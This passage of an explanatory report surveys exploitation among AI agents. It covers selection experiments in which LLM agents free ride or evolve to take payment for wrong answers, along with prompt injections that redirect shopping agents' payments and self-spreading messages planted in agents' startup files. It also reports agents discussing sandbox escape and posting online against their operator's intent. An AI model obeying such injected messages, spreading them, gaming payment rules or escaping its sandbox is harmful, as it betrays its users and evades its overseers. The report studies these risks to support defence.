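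OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks using attackers that had supplied none of its training data. This is closer to the Go test, but OpenAI doesn't report training any of these attackers specifically to beat Astra. Gray Swan's collected attacks weren't tailored to Astra through training either. PromptArmor's benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, but PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in showing that such attacks work.

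People disagree about whether any amount of practice could end prompt injection. Schneier on Security calls prompt injection impossible to prevent in general. A commenter there replied that the paper behind this claim is about jailbreaks. The commenter thinks current models may always be confusable because they read trusted and untrusted text in a single stream, but that a different design might keep the two apart.

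## Populations of language-model agents under selection

OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for finding weaknesses. Exploitative agents might also spread without anyone training them to exploit, if people copy whichever agents earn the most. Researchers have tested this by having language-model agents play games for points, then replacing low scorers with copies or variants of higher scorers.

### Free riding and replicator dynamics

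The standard model of free riding is the public goods game. Each of $n$ players has one unit and either keeps it or contributes it. The game multiplies the contributions by $k$ and divides the result equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. With $n_c$ contributors, the payoffs are

$$\pi_{\text{contribute}}=\frac{k\,n_c}{n},\qquad \pi_{\text{keep}}=\frac{k\,n_c}{n}+1.$$

Suppose there are four players and $k=2$. If everyone contributes, each gets 2. If one player keeps its unit, it gets 2.5 and the three contributors get 1.5 each. If nobody contributes, each has 1. A contributor gets back half of its own unit, so contributing lowers its payoff by 0.5 whatever the others do.

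Replicator dynamics describes how the mix of types in a population changes when types that earn more than average spread. If $x_i$ is the share of type $i$, $f_i$ its average payoff and $\bar f$ the average payoff of the whole population, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\,(f_i-\bar f).$$

Suppose 80% of a large population contributes and groups of four form at random. Contributors receive an average payoff of 1.7, free riders 2.2 and the whole population 1.8. The contributors' share therefore changes at a rate of 0.8 × (1.7 − 1.8) = −0.08, and after a tenth of a unit of time it falls from 80% to about 79.2%. The decline continues until hardly anyone contributes and the average payoff is close to 1.

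This calculation assumes that players never respond to each other. Language-model agents can refuse to help free riders, so experiments might turn out differently.

### Agents that meet in pairs

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a donor game, each starting with 10 units. In every round the agents were paired at random, and one agent in each pair could give units to the other, which received double the amount. No two agents met twice, so a donor couldn't expect the same partner to repay it, but it could see how that partner had recently treated others. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. The experiment ran for ten generations.

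Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents scored highest, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. The Claude agents' strategies punished free riders in increasingly intricate ways, while the GPT-4o agents' strategies became less trusting. Results also varied between runs of the same model, depending on the first strategies the agents happened to write.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) later compared models from different companies, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead. The study used the method of Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, in which models write complete strategies rather than choosing one move at a time. It tested GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles.

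Populations of 12 agents then evolved by a Moran process. At each step, one agent is copied with a probability proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces an agent chosen at random. This continues until only one attitude remains. The ranges below cover all twelve combinations of model and prompt, with 500 runs for each:

| Aggressive agents at the start | Aggressive takeovers expected by chance | Takeovers without noise | Takeovers with 10% of moves reversed |
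|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| 8 of 12 | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

Without noise, aggression always spread less than it would have by chance. Like extortioners, aggressive agents did badly against each other, and cooperative agents soon stopped cooperating with them. With the plainest prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned about 1.1 points a round against its cooperative strategies, while the cooperative strategies earned 3 against each other. Noise removed much of the cooperators' advantage, probably because accidental defections made them retaliate against each other.

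When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, takeovers by aggressive strategies rose from 2% to 23% in balanced populations without noise. But the rewritten aggressive strategies also earned 2.4 points a round against each other, up from 1.0, so they had evidently become less aggressive and begun to cooperate, which partly explains why they spread more.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents built on Kimi-K2 play by writing programs that received the opponent's code as input. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to use deception where it helped, and some simply to maximise their payoff. After every ten-round game, each agent could study its opponent's last program and write a new one.

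The researchers measured each type's average score against every other type and put these averages into the replicator equation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the starting mix determined which type won. The deceptive agents did not score much more than their opponents.

In the Coin Game, however, the plain maximisers took over from every starting mix. Two players collect coins on a grid, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to program, while the Coin Game also requires reasoning about positions and movement.

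### Groups of four and groups of 64

In a pair, an agent can punish the partner that exploited it, but in a larger public goods game, an agent that stops contributing hurts the other contributors as well as the free riders.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users, each with an agent. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the agents' strategies as programs, following instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. Users played in random groups, then compared payoffs with a randomly chosen user and were more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user had earned more. A small mutation rate kept all the models and attitudes available.

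The agents played three games for 2,000 generations: the public goods game, a game in which at least half the group had to contribute to avert a disaster, and one in which they harvested a shared resource that could run out. The table gives welfare on a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0%) to the best (100%):

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 |
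|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Averting a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups partly to selection between groups. A group of four sometimes consists entirely of public-spirited agents, which then earn a lot and attract imitators. This almost never happens by chance in a group of 64.

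In the public goods game, increasing the group size also reduced the return on contributing. The multiplier stayed at 2, so a contributor got back half of its unit in a group of four but only 1/32 in a group of 64. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effects of group size and lower return.

### One table or many

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the population but kept six players in each game. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total contributions reach 120, players keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability $p$.

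If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each has 20 left. If nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of $40(1-p)$. The group therefore does best by reaching the target when $p$ is above 1/2 and by contributing nothing when $p$ is below 1/2.

The researchers tested five models and found that most contributed about the same amount at every risk above zero:

| Model | Average contribution, at 10% and 90% risk | Tables of six copies that reached the target, over all risks |
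|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 100% |

Qwen typically contributed 2 units a round until the last round, when it contributed nothing in 93% of cases, whether or not the group needed the contribution. The effect is free riding, but the behavior looks more like a habit than a calculated attempt to profit from the others. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, while groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

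Other models could benefit from Grok's large contributions. A single GPT-5.6 Luna agent grouped with five Grok agents contributed only 10.5 units on average. At 90% risk, it ended with an expected 30.6 units, compared with 5.8 for each Grok agent.

Huynh and colleagues then used the payoffs from these games to simulate selection among the models. Agents play at randomly drawn tables of six. One agent compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's model with probability

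$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is how much more the other agent earns and $\beta$, the strength of selection, is 1 in the main results. New models arrive so rarely that each either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The simulation gives the share of time that each model would hold the whole population in the long run:

| Risk | Leading model, one table (6 agents) | Target reached | Leading model, many tables (30 agents) | Target reached |
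|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Qwen, 89% of the time | 9% | Qwen, 100% | 0% |
| 50% | Qwen, 66% | 28% | Gemini, 100% | 100% |
| 90% | Qwen, 47% | 47% | Gemini, 100% | 100% |

Choosing a model at random would give a success rate of 75% or 76%, so with one table, selection made groups less successful at every risk level. The 47% success rate at the highest risk level comes almost entirely from periods when Gemini or GPT-5.6 Luna dominates the population, since tables of Qwen agents hardly ever succeed.

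At 10% risk, members of a group that contributes nothing keep an average of 36 units each, so missing the target is not in itself a mistake. Qwen populations averaged only 19.5 units because they contributed most of the units needed to reach the target and still missed it.

The effect of population size follows from a simple property of the game. Two players at the same table face the same catastrophe, so the difference between their expected payoffs depends only on their contributions, $x_i$ and $x_j$:

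$$u_i-u_j=c\,(x_j-x_i),$$

where $c$ is 1 if the table reaches the target and $1-p$ if it doesn't. Whoever contributes less at a table earns more than the others there, even if this ruins the whole table.

At 90% risk, for example, six Gemini agents keep 20 units each. If a Qwen agent replaces one of them, its expected payoff is 9.52 units, and the five remaining Gemini agents expect 9.16 each. The Qwen agent earns less than half of what each Gemini agent earned before, but slightly more than the other five, which are its only competitors. A Gemini agent that compares itself with the Qwen agent has a 59% chance of copying it.

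In a population of 30, a Gemini agent meets the single Qwen agent in 5 of every 29 games, so it averages about 18.1 units. The Qwen agent still gets 9.52, because its presence harms every game it plays. The probability that a Gemini agent copies the Qwen agent falls to about 0.02%. Even one extra agent changes the result at this risk. With seven agents, a Gemini agent avoids the Qwen agent in one game out of six, which raises its average to 11.0. At 50% risk, Gemini wins in populations of eight or more.

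The same effect let extortion persist in very small populations, where an extortioner only has to outscore a few rivals. In spatial models of replicators, too, parasites can wipe out the hosts near them while hosts elsewhere survive.

Although Gemini succeeds in the larger population, at 50% risk a single Gemini agent takes over a population of Qwen agents only about once in 120,000 attempts. A single Claude agent takes over a Qwen population 52% of the time, probably because Claude pays slightly more than an equal share and a few Claude agents can cover Qwen's missing payments. Once Claude has taken over, a single Gemini agent replaces it 87% of the time, since Gemini reaches the same target while paying slightly less.

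The main winners stayed the same under stronger selection and when the games were resampled, but they depended on which models were available. Without Qwen, GPT-5.6 Luna led the one-table population at every risk level. When selection was a tenth as strong, no model held that population more than 34% of the time.

The prompt probably mattered too. All the selection results come from a prompt that hints twice at an equal split. Without the hints, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units and its tables began to reach the target, so Qwen would probably not have won as the lowest contributor.

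These results can be reconciled with Willis and colleagues' finding that larger numbers made cooperation harder, because that study put more players into each game, while Huynh and colleagues added more tables of the same size. Having many separate groups can help cooperation, since an agent that damages its own group then falls behind agents in the others.

Huynh and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and others that selected prompts directly. Cooperation gave way to defection when selection favoured successful individuals, but persisted when it favoured successful groups. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network, and their prompts evolved for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted, but its stability depended heavily on the network's structure.

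### Selection or drift in the rewriting

When a language model writes the next generation's prompts, the population can change even if payoffs have no influence, because the model may tend to make every prompt longer or more careful. The donor game couldn't separate this drift from selection.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) added a control for it in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. In their market, 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions they received before each problem. They had no memory, got no feedback and didn't know they were in a market.

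Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other charged them 1 unit for each token, or piece of text, they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. Claude wrote the new agent's prompt by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude didn't know the payment rules either.

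In the neutral condition, there were no payments. The researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with variants of randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
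| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The changes in the neutral condition weren't statistically significant, but they suggest that rewriting alone may make answers longer and more accurate. Accuracy rose about half as much without selection as it did with fines, so comparing only the first and last rounds could have greatly overstated the effect of selection.

Pilgrim and colleagues therefore compared the final round of each market with that of the neutral condition. Accuracy was significantly higher with fines, and both accuracy and token use were significantly lower with token charges. They attribute these three differences to selection. Token use with fines was higher, but not significantly different from the neutral result, so the difference may have been drift.

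The token market provides the clearest evidence of selection, because its population moved in the opposite direction from the neutral population. In eight of ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. Evolved prompts included instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", which discouraged Claude from writing out the steps it needed to get the answers right.

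The successful agents in this market took full payment for mostly wrong answers. They exploited a payment rule that didn't require correct answers, much like the Tierra program that reserved extra memory to get more processor time. The agents never traded or communicated, so they didn't exploit each other. Selection for cheap answers was enough to produce this behavior, and no agent needed to plan to cheat.

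None of these experiments changed the models' weights, the numbers set during training. Selection acted on prompts, written strategies, programs or the choice of model. It could therefore spread behaviour that existing models already produced or that a new prompt could bring out, but it couldn't give a model new abilities. Piche and colleagues did train models, which became greedy, but they didn't select agents from a population by payoff. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by El and Zou in which training models to compete for an audience's approval also increased harmful behaviour, which suggests that competitive training is worth testing separately.

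Much of the evidence about takeovers is also calculated from measured payoffs; Huynh and colleagues, for example, never let deployed agents replace one another. Willis and colleagues point out that real users may stay with a model out of brand loyalty or because switching is costly, so a model with a higher payoff might spread more slowly than in their simulation.

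## Exploitation among AI agents in actual use

Agents in actual use change more slowly than the populations in the selection experiments, because most run on a handful of models whose weights stay fixed between updates. Thousands of agents can be copies of one model with different instructions. Meanwhile, attackers can keep trying new messages and reuse whatever works. A deployed agent is more like the frozen KataGo than the agents in AlphaStar's league, which kept learning from their exploiters.

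Deployed agents change when a company updates its model or users switch to another one. Some also change through memory. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant with over 40,000 active installations according to *AgentWorm* (2026), keeps files between sessions. A message that gets into those files can alter the agent's behaviour long after the conversation ends, even though the model stays the same.

### Buyers' and sellers' agents

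*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves a certain dish and has live music. It searches for businesses, questions their agents, receives offers and pays for one. A purchase is worth twice the average price to the customer if it meets every requirement, and nothing otherwise. If the average price is $20, a customer who pays that price gains $20 from the right meal and loses $20 on the wrong one.

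The researchers then gave some businesses dishonest descriptions, with invented awards, fake reviews, false warnings about competitors or prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much easier to manipulate, and prompt injections often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business.

Every model also favored the first offer it received. Customers' agents chose that offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted deception best, took the first offer every time in some conditions. A business could therefore profit by answering quickly, without deceiving anyone.

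In these tests, the exploiters were businesses' agents using tactics that the researchers wrote, and no agent learned from earlier sales. Sellers in a real market would have a strong incentive to learn, and Bansal and colleagues warn that they could compete to respond faster instead of offering something better. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

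### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents and describes the site as having no human users. Meta bought it in March, according to a Reuters report listed in *Form Without Function* (2026).

*When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how people bypassed the check meant to admit only agents and ran large campaigns of spam and hidden prompt injections. Genuine agents also followed files in which their owners had set out the agents' beliefs, personality and posting habits, so a manipulative agent may have been doing what its owner wanted.

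Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied nine days of posts and comments by 27,269 agents. Social engineering (manipulating a target by persuasion or deception) made up 31.9% of the attacks they identified, and prompt injection made up 3.7%. Hostile posts got six times as much engagement as ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that social engineering worked far better than prompt injection, but these figures don't measure how often an agent did what the attacker wanted. They classed 88.8% of comments as shallow, so a reply is weak evidence that an agent was persuaded.

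Agents have also used other people's resources without being asked. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 messages on a German site over six weeks, some of which shared test answers, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents from posting online.

### Messages that agents pass on

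Some messages persuade an agent to send them to other agents. Like Tierra's first parasites, they can't copy themselves and depend on a host to do it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied such messages in simulated teams of six coding agents. One agent started with instructions to spread an idea, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI over people, and could only send direct messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end.

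The messages evolved while the agents' models stayed the same. Another language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrote the first agent's instructions over several generations, and the researchers scored each version by how well the idea spread. Harmful ideas generally spread less than harmless ones. This differs from the biological trade-off between harm and spread, because some models refused to adopt harmful ideas.

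The spread of ideas also depended on how the agents were connected. Few ideas got through when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to pass the idea to the rest. The messages had evolved in teams where the first agent could contact everyone, so they had not been selected for surviving a second step.

In another experiment, agents modelled on OpenClaw met in pairs and lost their working memory between meetings, but kept their files. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports that 88% of attempts to pass a message on came from agents that had copied it into the file they load at the start of every session. These attempts succeeded 55% of the time. The other 12% came from agents that had saved it in an ordinary file, and succeeded 17% of the time. The overall success rate was therefore

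$$0.88\times0.55+0.12\times0.17\approx0.50.$$

If each attempt at infection succeeded half the time and every infected agent tried to infect one other, a message would survive five steps only about 3% of the time. If each agent tried to infect three others instead, it would infect 1.5 on average, and the message could keep spreading until it ran out of new hosts. A message that dies out in a small test might therefore spread in a network where agents have more contacts.

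In the same report, the researchers searched archived Moltbook posts and found several attempts to start such a chain, but none that spread. Other evidence also comes from experiments. *AgentWorm* describes a self-copying attack on OpenClaw that its researchers built. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's September 2026 disclosure that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that agents copied into their own emails and files. Unlike the human spammers on Moltbook, GPT-Red had learned to attack through training. OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulated tools.

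### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves used one of Binance's own AI tools to help steal about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange. They had taken over an engineer's computer in September through a fake job interview. On 20 October, they used that computer and the AI tool to gain control of two other developers' systems (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). Nine days later, they began withdrawing money with stolen credentials.

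The exploiters here were people. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods. This could mean that they tricked the tool with a prompt injection or just used it with the engineer's own access.

Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the other steps were familiar and that none required a model. The theft therefore shows that an AI tool inside a company can become part of an attack, but it is poor evidence of agents exploiting each other. It also isn't clear that the thieves would have failed without the tool.

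### Do copies of one model share one weakness?

If an attack works on one copy of a model, it seems likely to work on the others. Suppose 1,000 agents all run on the same model, and a new attack has a 20% chance of working on any given model. The chance that all 1,000 fail together is then 20%. If the agents are divided among five models with unrelated weaknesses, that chance falls to $0.2^5$, or about one in 3,000.

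However, the expected number of failures is 200 in both cases, and the chance that at least one group fails rises from 20% to $1-0.8^5$, or 67%. Variety helps when the main danger is that everything fails at once, but it can increase the risk when one compromised agent is enough to let an attacker in, as one engineer's computer was enough at Binance.

Measurements partly support the assumption that different models have different weaknesses. In the coding teams, the idea of AI supremacy spread among DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-Red's attacks often failed on defenders they weren't written for, and the attacker trained against KataGo won only a few percent of its games against other Go programs.

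The preference for first offers, by contrast, appeared in every model in the marketplace, so switching models would have given little protection. Using different software may not help much either. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) explains that earlier self-spreading attacks worked on only one agent platform, and presents a method of searching several for weak points. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) attributes four different attacks on agents in July 2026 to the same flaw.

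Copies of the same model also don't always fail together, because an agent's instructions and circumstances can matter as much as its model. GPT-5.4 resisted the AI supremacy idea in the coding team, but in the chain of paired agents it was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with an empty startup file were the most susceptible, while agents with a coding job and a queue of work passed messages on less often.

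Shared models also have an advantage, since one update can protect every copy. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures as an earlier model on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injections. But an update can also introduce a new weakness into every copy at once, and people who run their own copies may not install the update.

### Protecting networks of agents

The best-tested measure, and one of the easiest to apply, is a one-paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's standing instructions. It reduced the spread of such ideas to almost nothing. The researchers then evolved more than 150 new messages over 15 generations against Claude Haiku 4.5 agents with the warning, and none spread beyond a single step. This is a better test than replaying old attacks, but it used only one model and far less effort than went into attacking KataGo or training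 GPT-Red. The warning might make agents too suspicious of legitimate instructions from colleagues.

Companies can also train models to resist self-copying messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the message planted in its startup file and warned the next agent about it. According to Cross, OpenAI plans to train future models against such messages. Outside commentators recommend limiting which agents can write to files or send messages.

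Locking the startup file would block the route that worked best in the paired-agent experiment. The benefit might be smaller than the gap between 55% and 17% suggests, because agents that copied the message into that file may already have been more strongly persuaded. Locking the file would also stop agents from saving useful lessons in it. People also have to switch protections on, and *AgentWorm* found that none of the public OpenClaw configurations it examined had enabled the controls that could have stopped its attack.

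Identity checks make it easier to trace and exclude an attacker, but Moltbook's checks failed to keep humans out. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that linking an agent to a human operator was optional there. Requiring the link would help with tracing but reduce users' privacy. It would be less effective against attackers with stolen identities, such as the thieves who used Binance employees' credentials.

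Charging for each new agent would make large spam campaigns more expensive. At $1 an agent, 10,000 agents would cost $10,000, which might be more than the spam earns but would be trivial to someone stealing billions. Honest users would also have to pay. The evidence for this measure is indirect. When the organisers of the prisoner's dilemma tournament limited each institution to 20 players, the Southampton team still won the noisy event, but by a smaller margin.

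Liability would give companies a reason to pay for protection. In *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, the Korean lawyer 이 (2026) argues that a company is responsible for what its AI does even if another firm supplied the model. This is a legal position, not evidence that liability reduces attacks. It also makes the company that deployed the agent pay, and that company may be easier to pursue than a foreign attacker.

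One recommended safeguard is to separate permission to read from permission to change, and permission to draft from permission to send. An agent that summarises documents, for example, does not need permission to email customer records to outsiders. Such limits reduce the damage from a successful attack, but they also make the agent less useful. Bansal and colleagues suggest keeping people involved in high-stakes purchases, which would take up some of the time that agents are supposed to save.

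The Binance theft is stronger evidence for another of 이's recommendations, which is to prepare a way to cut off access immediately. The attackers took almost $400 million in the first transactions. Binance received an alert and began investigating, but the attackers then took another $1.4 billion in bitcoin and made further withdrawals. The company said it lost valuable time because it had to work out how to revoke their access during the theft.
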